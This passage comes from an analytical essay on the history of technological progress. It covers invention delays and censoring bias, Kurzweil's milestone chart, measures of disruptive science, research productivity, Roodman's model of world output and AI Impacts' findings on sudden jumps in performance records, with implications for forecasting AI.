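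Crawford avoids some of this trouble by counting only practical inventions. He treats early light bulbs that burned out too quickly as prototypes and dates the invention later. This definition suits an economic forecast better, but someone still has to decide how long a bulb must last to count as practical.

It may be typical for an invention to work before it is useful. In Korzekwa's account of how major technologies arrive, the first version almost always has very little practical value. The first steam-powered ship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a whole day to send a message about as long as two tweets, and failed completely after three weeks. The first laser didn't make a spot bright enough to photograph for publication.

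Korzekwa's explanation is that people racing towards a milestone sacrifice other qualities to reach it. To get a First World War bomber across the ocean, engineers had to put range ahead of nearly every other quality, including the ability to carry bombs. Theodore Maiman was the first to build a working laser partly because his competitors were trying to build more practical ones, which were harder to make.

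Korzekwa's main exception is the atomic bomb. Because of secrecy, wartime urgency and extremely scarce materials, the Manhattan Project solved many of the practical problems before its first test. He thinks the same could happen with AI, so that even a first version could be powerful enough to be dangerous under conditions such as a multi-billion-dollar state effort.

The second pattern is fast improvement after the first version. The highest intensity of artificial light doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945, and about every six months for more than 15 years after the laser arrived in 1960. Over 15 years, the earlier rate multiplies intensity by less than 3 and the later one by about a billion. Surgeons were using lasers on eyes within 18 months of the laser's arrival. Enos found that in oil refining, improvements to a process after its first commercial use were as significant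 as the original innovation. Korzekwa suggests that a first version leaves many easy improvements undone, and that people learn faster once they have a real device. He considers this pattern less reliable than the first, because progress in computer hardware stayed remarkably smooth through several changes of underlying technology.

His other two patterns concern the years before an advance. Progress has usually been speeding up already, as it did before the laser with explosively driven flashes and better discharge lamps. Experts also still disagree about what will work. Few of the researchers competing to build a laser expected the winning design to succeed, and some Manhattan Project scientists thought the bomb would fail.

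If AI follows these patterns, important new capabilities will first appear in rather poor systems and then improve quickly, and researchers will disagree about whether each one is possible until just before it appears. However, most of Korzekwa's cases came from the AI Impacts search for sudden jumps, which favours technologies with a clear first version and a burst of improvement. Technologies that grew gradually out of earlier ones, as mobile phones did, have no obvious first version whose usefulness could be judged. The bias is only partial, since penicillin and several other candidates turned out to have followed rapid earlier progress. Still, the patterns are better evidence about what happens after a distinct breakthrough than about whether AI will have one.

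### Have the gaps shrunk since 1900?

Lynn's averages fell from 37 years to 14, and Crawford expects delays to be much shorter now than two centuries ago. Part of any such decline may come from censoring. A list that ends in 1970 can include something that became possible in 1930 only if it was invented within 40 years.

Suppose that four inventions become possible in each of the years below, and that people always take 10, 30, 50 and 100 years to produce them, so the delays don't get shorter over time. A historian then lists every invention made by 1970.

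| Became possible | Waits on the list | Waits missing | Average wait on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1850 | 10, 30, 50, 100 | none | 47.5 |
| 1900 | 10, 30, 50 | 100 | 30 |
| 1930 | 10, 30 | 50, 100 | 20 |
| 1950 | 10 | 30, 50, 100 | 10 |

The historian would find that waits had fallen by almost four-fifths in a century. Potter's survey can show a similar fall for the same reason, because nothing that became possible after 1926 could have a gap of more than 100 years by 2026, however slow people were.

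We can look for the effect in real data using Enos's 35 inventions. Here are his intervals from invention to first sale, grouped first by date of invention and then by date of first sale.

| Group | Cases | Mean (years) | Median (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented in the 1700s | 5 | 6.4 | 6 |
| Invented in the 1800s | 8 | 32.8 | 26 |
| Invented 1900–45 | 22 | 8.3 | 7.5 |
| On sale before 1900 | 6 | 6.7 | 6 |
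| On sale 1900–19 | 8 | 18.1 | 8.5 |
| On sale 1920–39 | 9 | 15.7 | 8 |
| On sale 1940–53 | 12 | 12.6 | 8.5 |

Grouped by date of invention, twentieth-century inventions appear to have reached the market four times as fast as nineteenth-century ones. But Enos's latest source dates from 1958, so his data could not include any invention made after 1879 that took as long as the fluorescent lamp, which took 79 years. Grouping inventions by the date they reached the market removes this limit, because slow inventions such as the cotton picker, first sold in 1942, then count toward the twentieth century. Grouped this way, the mean delay still falls after 1900, but the median hardly changes. The five eighteenth-century inventions, all textile machines or steam engines, reached the market as quickly as those of the twentieth century.

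Another way to remove the ceiling is to give every invention the same amount of time to reach the market. The most recent invention in the table is from 1945, so 13 years is the longest window that all 35 had before 1958. Among inventions that reached the market within 13 years, the mean interval is 7.3 years for the nineteenth century and 7.0 for the twentieth. The fourfold speed-up disappears, but this is a weak test because only three nineteenth-century inventions reached the market that quickly.

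Lynn's finding that incubation fell from 30 years to 9 is harder to dismiss. He selected innovations by when their commercial development began. If he also sorted them into periods by that date, a product from 1950 could have come from a discovery made in 1850, and censoring would not explain the fall. But he had only twenty innovations across three periods, or about seven in each. Replacing one 9-year incubation with one as long as the fluorescent lamp's would raise the average of seven cases by ten years.

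There are also reasons to expect a real speed-up. The world has far more researchers than it had in 1900, and they hear about each other's work sooner. The Commission pointed to output per hour worked in the private economy, which rose by 2% a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and by about 3.2% a year from 1947 to 1965. But the earlier period included the Depression, and the later figure was 2.5% excluding farming.

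Better evidence would come from lists drawn up in advance. A researcher could take the inventions that engineers said they wanted in 1900, 1930 and 1960, establish when each became feasible, and track them all, including those that still don't exist. Something feasible in 1930 and still missing in 2026 would count as a wait of at least 96 years. Medical statisticians treat patients who are still alive at the end of a trial similarly. If the speed-up is real, a larger share of the inventions on the later lists should have arrived within, say, 20 years of becoming feasible. If it is an artefact, the shares should be about equal, and slow inventions from the later lists should keep appearing.

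A machine as intelligent as a person would have been on the 1960 list, four years after the Dartmouth workshop. Nobody could have said then when it would become feasible, because nobody knew how much computing power it would need.

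## Counts of milestones, patents and growth across eras

One way to test whether technology has sped up is to time individual inventions, though censoring can make the waits seem to shrink when they have not. Another is to compare the number of milestones, patents or scientific papers in each period, or the amount of economic output. Researchers who have made these comparisons disagree about whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, and some have drawn opposite conclusions from the same data.

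### Kurzweil's milestones

Kurzweil's best-known evidence for acceleration is a chart in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. The Singularity is his name for a time, around 2045, when he expects machine intelligence to have made change so fast that it transforms human life. Much of the chart's data came from Theodore Modis, a physicist who makes forecasts from growth curves. Modis gathered lists of the most important events in history. When several lists had events at about the same date, he combined those events into one "canonical milestone". He had 28 milestones in the end, from the Big Bang to the internet.

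For each milestone, the chart shows how long ago it happened and how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along them multiplies the number of years by ten. The points fall close to a straight line, with shorter and shorter gaps towards the present. If the line has a slope of one, then

gap to the next milestone = c × years before the present

where c is a constant. If c is one half, a milestone 10,000 years ago has a gap of 5,000 years after it, and one 100 years ago has a gap of 50. The number of milestones per year is one divided by the gap, a conversion that *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* faults Kurzweil for leaving out. The result is a hyperbolic curve, which rises to infinity at a definite date. Exponential growth, by contrast, never becomes infinite.

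The formula always puts that date at the present. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), a blogger who read the chart this way complained that the Singularity should be about to happen, not 40 years away. Kurzweil replied by email that nobody can validly extend a graph with two logarithmic axes, and that a forecast needs a linear time axis. He was right, but that means the chart can't be used to date the Singularity. It could still show that milestones have been coming faster, if the lists cover all periods equally well.

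### How a steady history produces the same line

Lists of milestones probably don't show that technological progress has accelerated. Suppose that one important event has happened every ten years for the last 10,240 years, which makes 1,024 events with no acceleration. A historian who wants a short list keeps the events from 10, 20 and 40 years ago and so on, doubling the distance each time, because she remembers recent history in more detail. She ends up with eleven events, and the gaps between them shrink from 5,120 years to 10, even though the original events were evenly spaced.

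| Listed event (years ago) | Gap to the next listed event (years) | Events she left out of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10,240 | 5,120 | 511 |
| 2,560 | 1,280 | 127 |
| 640 | 320 | 31 |
| 160 | 80 | 7 |
| 40 | 20 | 1 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 |

Every gap is half the age of the event before it, so the points lie on a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. The full list of 1,024 events would have given a flat line, since all its gaps are ten years. If the historian had picked events at less regular intervals, the points would be scattered but would still slope the same way. *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), a blog post, argues that anchoring a timeline to the present day in this way can explain all of Modis's data.

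The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had similar doubts about a pattern of his own. His *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* lists turning points, each half as far from the year 2040 as the one before. Measured in 80-year lifetimes, modern humans began to spread from Africa 512 lifetimes before 2040, agriculture came 128 lifetimes before it, and the industrial revolution came 4 lifetimes before it. He allowed each date an error of about 10%, which is some 4,000 years for the spread from Africa, and several entries combine many events. He also warned readers that he might be biased, since he was born in 1963 and would very much like 2040 to fit the pattern.

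Schmidhuber then imagined a historian in 1525 looking back at three milestones: the arrival of Western printing around 1444, Columbus reaching America 48 years later, and the start of the Reformation about 24 years after that. If each later gap were also half the previous one, the remaining gaps would add up to 24 years, and the milestones would converge around 1540. His explanation is that people and societies may give equal amounts of memory to longer and longer stretches of the past, so that the period from two to four lifetimes ago gets about as much as the period from four to eight.

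Kurzweil's defence is that independent lists agree. He plotted fifteen of them, from sources that included the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History, and found much the same line in each. This is a good answer to the suspicion that he picked events to suit himself, but it does little against the memory problem, because all fifteen compilers could share it. Schmidhuber points out that Kurzweil's historians are all contemporary. Lists written in 1525 or 1800 would make a better check. If the acceleration is real, old and new lists should converge on the same date, but if it comes from memory, each list should converge on the date it was written.

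The pace of events probably did increase. The world had about 4 million people in 10,000 BCE and has more than 8 billion now, and so many more people should produce more inventions per century. The 2006 blog post makes the same point about the last two thousand years, when population growth alone could account for the speed-up. But we can't use the chart to measure the acceleration, because a perfectly steady history would give the same line.

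People who accept the same milestones can still draw opposite conclusions about the future. Modis fitted them with an S-shaped logistic curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. According to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, he estimated that the world had passed the peak around 1990.

### Inventions per head

Huebner (2005), a physicist working for the US Navy, found that innovation had been declining for more than a century. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, published the same year as Kurzweil's book, he took 7,198 events since the end of the Middle Ages from a published history of science and technology, counted them by year, and divided the counts by world population. The curve he fitted peaks in 1873. He also found that the number of patents issued to Americans, divided by the US population, peaked in 1916.

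Huebner concluded that technology was already 85% of the way to an economic limit. He expected the rate of innovation to fall in 2024 below its Dark Ages peak of three events a year per billion people.

The decline depends on dividing by population. Huebner's fitted curve falls from about 16 events a year per billion people in 1900 to about 6 in 2000. But the population rose from 1.6 billion to 6.1 billion over the century, so the total implied by the curve rises from about 26 events a year to about 36. Huebner acknowledges that the twentieth century had more innovations than the nineteenth.

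World population is also an odd denominator, because much of its growth was in poor countries where few people had the chance to do research, as Huebner recognised. Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, argues that the people who produce innovations are a shrinking percentage of humanity. The patent figures avoid that problem, but they depend on what the patent office accepts and on whether firms think a patent is worth the fee.

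A critic quoted in Arthur Magazine's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005) called the list arbitrary, with "no basis as a measure of innovation". It has 37 separate entries for space shuttle missions, for instance. Huebner argues that such padding makes recent decades look more innovative than they were, so the true decline must be steeper. He may be right, but compilers can also miss recent events whose importance is not yet clear, which would make recent decades look less innovative. In the same article, Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, suggests that researchers instead track capabilities such as transport speed or the cost of computing. He adds that some of these have grown exponentially and some have not.

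### Disruptive papers and patents

Papers and patents come with dates and reference lists, so a researcher can count them without deciding which ones mattered. *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2021; published in *Nature* in 2023) used the references to measure how far each paper or patent broke with earlier work.

They reasoned that if a paper makes older work obsolete, later authors will cite it without citing the work it was built on. Their measure, the CD index, looks at papers published in the five years after the one in question:

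CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

The score is (F − B) / (F + B + R), where F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only its references. A score of 1 means the paper completely displaced its predecessors, and −1 means it reinforced them. If F is 6, B is 2 and R is 2, the score is (6 − 2) / 10 = 0.4. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. Kohn and Sham's 1965 paper on calculating electronic structure also contributed to a Nobel prize, but it scores −0.22 because it built on theorems that people went on using.

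Between 1945 and 2010, the average disruptiveness score of papers fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. Scores for drug and medical patents fell from 0.38 to 0.03 between 1980 and 2010. Titles also shifted from verbs such as "produce" and "form" towards "improve" and "enhance". Yet the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed almost constant. The average fell because the number of less disruptive ones grew, so these results don't show that the number of breakthroughs has fallen.

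#### Missing references

If a database has lost a paper's reference list, B and R must both be zero, so the index gives the paper the maximum score of 1 if anyone later cites it. In the example above, the two papers in B would move to F, the two in R would drop out, and the score would rise from 0.4 to 1.

Lost references alone can create a trend. Suppose the true average score is always 0.05, but 30% of the records from 1945 and 3% of those from 2010 lack references. The measured average would fall from about 0.34 to 0.08 with no change in the science.

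Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argued that flaws in the data drove the reported decline. A bug in plotting software had hidden about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with a disruptiveness score of exactly 1 from the original study's histograms, although its averages still included them. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents. They also checked the original documents of 100 papers and 100 patents recorded as having no references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have them.

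*Nature* published a version of this critique on 12 August 2026 under a milder title, "Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption". In a statement from VUB, the Brussels university where most of the critics work, their leader Vincent Ginis said almost all of the reported decline disappears after correction. He added that this doesn't show science is becoming more groundbreaking.

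The original team replied the same day. In an earlier version of the reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) objected that a fifth of the critics' main dataset was not research. It included obituaries, editorials, 456 *For Dummies* guides and 26 books by Dr. Seuss, which have no references to record. Of the 100 papers the critics sampled, 48 were also in the database used by the original study, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there. The team then ran the critics' own statistical model on the original data and still found a decline in disruptiveness of 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010, and 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010.

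Both sides may be largely right. A fall of 0.082 is much smaller than the original drops of 0.36 and 0.48 in the physical and social sciences, though the comparison is rough because the model also adjusts for other changes. This is consistent with missing references having caused much of the raw decline. But most papers score close to zero, so a small difference matters. By the team's calculation, an increase of 0.082 would move a mid-ranked paper above 93% of the others, and is almost as large as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

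#### Longer reference lists

Another objection applies even when the data include every reference. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) argue in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* that growth in publishing by itself lowers the index, partly because authors now cite more works. Suppose anyone who cites a paper has a 5% chance of also citing any given reference in it. With 5 references, the chance of citing at least one is 23%, and with 50 it is 92%. Ignoring R, the paper's score falls from 0.55 to −0.85 only because its reference list is longer. Park and colleagues had adjusted for this, but their critics dispute whether they adjusted enough. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, Petersen's group found that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015.

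The best evidence for a real decline would come from measures that use no citations. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline, in fields as distant as patent texts, mobile phones, Brazilian dance music and Japanese woodblock prints. The three researchers who wrote the original study also helped write this paper, and they found most of the studies by looking for work that cited four papers on the subject, including their own. Some of the non-citation results may also arise because the earliest items in a dataset have nothing earlier to be compared with. The first phones in a dataset, for example, are bound to look new.

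One study found that AI research became more disruptive after 2014, while another found that AI patents have become less disruptive over the past two decades.

### More researchers for the same growth

Economists have a different measure of slowdown, which divides the rate of improvement by the effort that went into it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define it as

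research productivity = growth rate / number of researchers

The leading example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The doubling continued for nearly half a century, but by the end it took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chips therefore fell by about 6.8% a year, compared with about 5% a year for seed yields.

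"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measured, for the whole US economy, growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra workers and equipment do not account for. Research effort rose by a factor of 23 between the 1930s and the 2000s, while research productivity, which is growth divided by research effort, fell by a factor of 41. Most of that fall comes from the rise in effort, since growth slowed by less than half.

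Measuring progress by percentage growth instead of absolute gains makes a large difference here. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, the number that engineers add each year rises about a million-fold in forty years. Even with 18 times as many researchers, that is some 58,000 times as many added transistors per researcher. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title. Economists naturally use percentages because people usually think of living standards as growing by a certain percentage each year, but someone who wants to know when a machine will reach a fixed level of ability has no particular reason to prefer them.

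The usual explanations for why each percentage point of growth takes more researchers are that people find the easy ideas first, and that each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. *Spreading Out Across Expanding Idea Space* (Ganguli, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues that inventors' ideas have also moved further apart. In the nineteenth century, up to one in twenty US patents led to a dispute over who had invented the same thing first, as when Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for a telephone patent on the same day in 1876. That rate has since fallen by more than 98%.

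In their model, inventors choose places around a circle of possible ideas, and each pays a fixed cost in education and equipment to get started. When that cost rises, inventors need more customers to cover it, so they settle further from their rivals. In the simplest version, a fourfold rise in the cost doubles the distance between neighbours. Each invention then brings twice the improvement but takes four times the research spending, so a dollar of research buys half as much improvement. Neighbours also learn less from one another because their work has less in common. With realistic numbers, Ganguli and colleagues attribute roughly 40% of the long-run fall in US research productivity to this spreading out. That percentage depends on the model being right, but the fall in disputes is independent evidence that inventors did move apart.

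The evidence from the text of 11 million patents depends more on the choice of method. Patents have become less alike since 1836 if similarity is measured with a modern language model, but more alike, by about the same amount, if it is measured with an older method based on shared words. Ganguli and colleagues chose between the methods partly by testing which was better at recognising known cases of the same invention. Without such a test, a researcher could have reported either trend.

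### The growth of world output

Economic output can be compared across eras without deciding what counts as an invention. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) studies gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Over that period, annual output rose from $1.6 billion to $73.6 trillion in constant dollars.

Leaving out the random part, his model says that the growth rate of the economy depends on its size:

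g = s × y^B

Here g is the growth rate, y is gross world product, s is a constant, and B is how strongly the growth rate responds to the size of the economy. If B is zero, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If B is greater than zero, a bigger economy grows faster, because more people and more wealth produce more ideas, which produce more wealth. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55.

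With that value, every doubling of the economy multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. World output last doubled between 2000 and 2019. The next doubling would take 13 years, the one after it 9, then 6, and so on. This infinite series of doublings would take about 41 years in total, so output would become infinite around 2060.

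Roodman's full model adds random shocks at every moment to represent plagues, wars and lucky inventions. It puts the median date of the explosion at 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. This date is earlier than the one calculated above because it reflects growth over the whole of history, while that calculation starts from the recent pace. Under the simple formula, a world economy on course to reach infinity in 2047 would have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019, but actual growth had averaged under 4% since 2000. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* reports that the model gives even odds of annual growth of at least 30% by 2043.

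Infinite output is impossible, as Roodman says, so the formula must fail at some point. A similar formula has already failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a curve to world population and, not very seriously, predicted that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That day has now passed, with a little over 8 billion people alive. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

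Another report from Open Philanthropy, which employed Roodman, explains why the acceleration stopped. For thousands of years, more output meant more surviving children, and more people meant more ideas. From the late nineteenth century, people in richer countries began to have fewer children, so more output no longer led to more people. Income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly steady rate for the past 150 years. If AI systems could do the work of researchers, more output could again mean more minds producing ideas, and the acceleration could restart. The report's explanation gives no reason to expect a restart without such a change.

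#### Smooth curve or separate jumps

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, researcher Ben Garfinkel doubts that the ancient data can support a smooth growth curve. Growth may have jumped a few times, notably with farming and industry, and been fairly steady or even slowing in between. He thinks it may also have been too irregular before modern times for any simple formula to describe.

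The early figures are weak. Roodman's number for 10,000 BCE is an estimated population of 4 million multiplied by an assumed subsistence income of $400. A standard set of population estimates, which Huebner also used, includes the remark that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often."

Long gaps in the record also make it hard to tell when growth happened. The first two points in Roodman's series are 5,000 years apart. If an economy doubled over such a period, it might have grown by 0.014% every year, or by 1% a year for 70 years and not at all for the other 4,930. Both histories would produce the same two points, so no statistical method could choose between them without further evidence. Archaeologists' radiocarbon dates provide some of that evidence. Garfinkel collected studies suggesting that farming brought separate bursts of population growth in different regions.

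Roodman's own tests also count against a perfectly smooth curve. When he fitted the model to data up to 1700 and used it to predict 1820, actual output was higher than in 95% of the simulated histories. Output was surprisingly high again in 1870 and 1913, and has been surprisingly low since 1990. He accepts that growth may have come in jumps, but notes that Robin Hanson, an economist who treats history as a series of jumps, also expected very large changes within a century, with the economy doubling in days or weeks.

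The difference would matter most for how much warning people get. On a smooth curve, growth should climb well above its recent rate for years before any explosion. A jump could come after a century of ordinary growth, and the timing of two or three earlier jumps is very little help in predicting the next. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, written by someone who relies on the acceleration in his own arguments, calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit.

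### Disagreements about the world and about the counting

Kurzweil and Huebner reached opposite conclusions mainly because they counted differently. Kurzweil used lists that include fewer events the further back they go, while Huebner divided by a fast-growing population. Similarly, the average disruptiveness of papers can fall while the number of disruptive papers stays steady. Such disagreements can continue indefinitely without either side being wrong about what happened.

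Whether the average paper has become less disruptive is partly a factual question, and historians of science could help settle it by reading a sample of old and new papers without relying on reference lists. Accounts of smooth growth and accounts of sudden jumps also disagree about what happened, but the evidence that would decide between them may no longer exist.

The slowdown in research productivity and the long acceleration of output are probably both real, and they are compatible. Growth sped up as long as a larger economy led to a larger population. When that stopped being true, the leading economies kept growing steadily by putting more and more effort into research. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in chips was falling so fast that the number of researchers has to double about every ten years to keep Moore's law going. Anyone who extends such a trend into the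 future therefore assumes that research effort will keep growing. For AI, that growth depends on money, chips, and increasingly on how much of the research AI systems do themselves.

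## Sudden jumps in performance records

Premodern figures for world output are too sparse to show whether the economy grew smoothly or in jumps. Records of what machines and structures could do, such as the fastest Atlantic crossing or the longest bridge, are often better because people noted who broke them and when. From 2015 to 2020, AI Impacts, whose project supplied most of Korzekwa's cases, searched such records for discontinuities. A discontinuity is a single advance equal to many years of progress on some measure at the previous rate. If discontinuities are common, AI could arrive much earlier than a forecaster would expect by extending its recent trend.

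### Measuring a jump in years

For each new record, the researchers worked out how fast the measure had been improving beforehand, and then calculated

size of jump in years = (new record − last record) / old yearly improvement − years since the last record

In an example from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and stands at 600. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the development is 95 years ahead of the trend.

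A real example is the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, made by John Alcock and Arthur Brown in June 1919. Until then, the fastest way across was by ship. In AI Impacts' data, the record average speed of a passenger liner rose from 11.0 knots in 1841 to 26.1 knots in 1909, or about 0.22 knots a year. Alcock and Brown averaged 106 knots, about 80 knots faster than the 1909 record. At the old rate, ships would have needed 361 years to gain that much speed. Nearly ten of those years had already passed since the 1909 record, so the flight was 351 years ahead of the trend, the figure given in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel*.

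This calculation assumes that liners gained the same number of knots every year. If they instead gained the same percentage every year, about 1.3%, a fourfold increase in speed would take about 111 years, and the flight would be only 101 years ahead of the trend.

AI Impacts' researchers used their judgement to decide where each trend began and whether to fit a straight line or an exponential curve. According to *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they leaned towards exponential curves in unclear cases and rarely tried any other shape. They called a jump "large" if it was worth at least 100 years of progress, and "robust" if it clearly broke from an established trend. Argon flashes in 1943, for instance, were roughly 1,000 years ahead of earlier artificial lights in intensity, but the researchers had too few earlier figures to call that jump robust.

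### The ten largest breaks

The project studied 38 trends in 21 areas and found 88 jumps equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BCE | Tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, a steamship, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
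| First Atlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second working Atlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, a German long-range gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| Non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
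| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBCO, a ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) had at least one large and robust jump. The paper reports that such jumps occurred at an average rate of about 0.1% per trend per year and made up about 14% of all the progress in an average trend.

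These figures aren't a base rate for technology in general, because the researchers searched specifically for sudden cases. They gathered about ninety suggestions from Facebook, Quora, personal contacts and image searches for abrupt-looking graphs. They also offered rewards of $50 to $500 for strong examples, according to the magazine Discover. AI Impacts describes the sample as "heavily skewed" towards large jumps, and treats its results as a "loose upper bound" on how common such jumps are.

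The 32% also depends on what counts as one trend. The project tracked the tallest structure in three slightly different ways, which all give the same record in ancient times, so the Pyramid of Djoser accounts for three of the twelve trends with a large jump. If we count areas instead of trends, nine of the 21 areas, or 43%, had a large and robust jump.

Some famous technologies produced no jump. Penicillin, for example, caused no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling fast before doctors could have used the drug widely.

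### Short messages and large ships

Before 1858, a message took more than a week to cross the Atlantic by ship. The first transatlantic cable carried a 98-word message in about 16 hours. At that speed, a 1,400-word message would have taken nine and a half days, about as long as a fast steamship took to cross. Grace points out that the cable may have been no improvement for anything longer, and a 10,000-word report would have taken 68 days.

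The figure of 2,085 years is for a 140-character message, a length the researchers chose "somewhat arbitrarily" (AI Impacts, *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed*). Engineers often use a different measure, multiplying the amount of information a line can carry per second by the distance it covers. On that measure, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) reports no jump of more than ten years between 1840 and 2015, a period that includes both cables. AI Impacts later found errors in that study but thinks they probably don't affect this conclusion.

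The size of the *Great Eastern*'s jump depends even more on the method. The ship, which Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed, was about six times as large by volume as any other when it launched in 1858. AI Impacts had no long record for ships in general, so it used the largest British warships instead. *Historic trends in ship size*, its report, estimates that if warships had been growing by a steady percentage, the *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead of the trend in tonnage, a measure of cargo capacity, and 407 years ahead in weight.

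But the growth of warships was speeding up, and a hyperbola fits their tonnage well:

tonnage³ = 1 / (k × (1869 − year))

Here k is a constant. The curve reaches infinity in about 1869, much as Roodman's formula for world output does around the middle of this century. In 1852, 17 years before that date, the largest warship was the *Duke of Wellington*, at 3,759 tons. The *Great Eastern*, at 22,990 tons, was 6.1 times as large. Since 6.1 cubed is about 229, the formula predicts a ship of that size 17/229 of a year, or about four weeks, before the curve reaches infinity. By this formula, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 years early. The equivalent figure for weight is 13 years.

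Eleven years is also about the most that any ship launched in 1858 could have been ahead, because the curve predicts ships of unlimited size by 1869. The low figure therefore doesn't show that the *Great Eastern* was an ordinary step. The curve failed soon afterwards, as no ship was longer than the *Great Eastern* until 1899 or had a greater gross tonnage until 1901.

In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere used the 1899 date to measure the jump in another way, putting the *Great Eastern* 41 years ahead because other ships took that long to match its length. The same study gives two figures for Yuri Gagarin's 1961 orbit of the Earth, compared with earlier journeys round the world. Gagarin was one year ahead of the trend if every hour saved is equally impressive, but 27.5 years ahead if every halving of the journey time is. Neither scale is obviously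 right, although a trend in hours saved would eventually predict negative journey times.

### Range thresholds

Alcock and Brown's flight was 351 years ahead of the trend in Atlantic crossings, but aeroplanes themselves had been improving fairly steadily. AI Impacts found only one jump of more than ten years in aircraft speed records between 1903 and 1976, and that jump was 19 years ahead of the trend.

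The flight stands out because an aeroplane could not enter the Atlantic record until it could fly some 1,600 miles without stopping. The Wright brothers' machine of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record liner in 1909. Grace estimates that with enough range to cross the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But aeroplanes did not have enough range until 1919, so 16 years of improvement in aeroplane speed entered the Atlantic record at once.

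Intercontinental missiles also had to cross the whole ocean to count, and for them there is a minimum speed. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it travels like a thrown ball and has to start fast enough to reach its target. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at the best angle has

speed over the ground = √(g × distance / 2)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For 1,600 miles, this gives about 6,900 knots. The previous record for carrying a weapon across the Atlantic was 288 knots, the speed of a Lockheed Constellation in 1945. Any ballistic missile that could make the crossing would therefore have been at least 24 times as fast as the record. The Soviet R-7, the missile behind Sputnik, travelled at about 10,000 knots, which AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery*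 counts as a jump of about 500 years.

Grace argues that someone following rockets could have predicted this jump. Rockets were gaining speed faster than aeroplanes, and once they were fast enough to cross an ocean, the record for delivering a weapon had to jump.

A forecaster could look for similar thresholds in AI. If a company can use an AI system for some job only once the system can do the whole job without help, steady gains in reliability could cause a sudden rise in the number of such jobs it does. A forecaster who tracked reliability would have some warning, because it would improve steadily before the jump.

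### Measures that tend to jump

Most of the jumps in AI Impacts' data were in features of a product that aren't its main purpose, such as the size of a ship. Of the 16 trends in product features, 11 had a large jump. Six other trends came closer to measuring what a product is for, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day, and none had a large jump. Six is a small number, but the difference makes sense because an engineer can often push one feature very far by giving up others. The Paris Gun, for example, was inaccurate, carried a small payload and needed new barrels frequently. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anybody thought it worth building.

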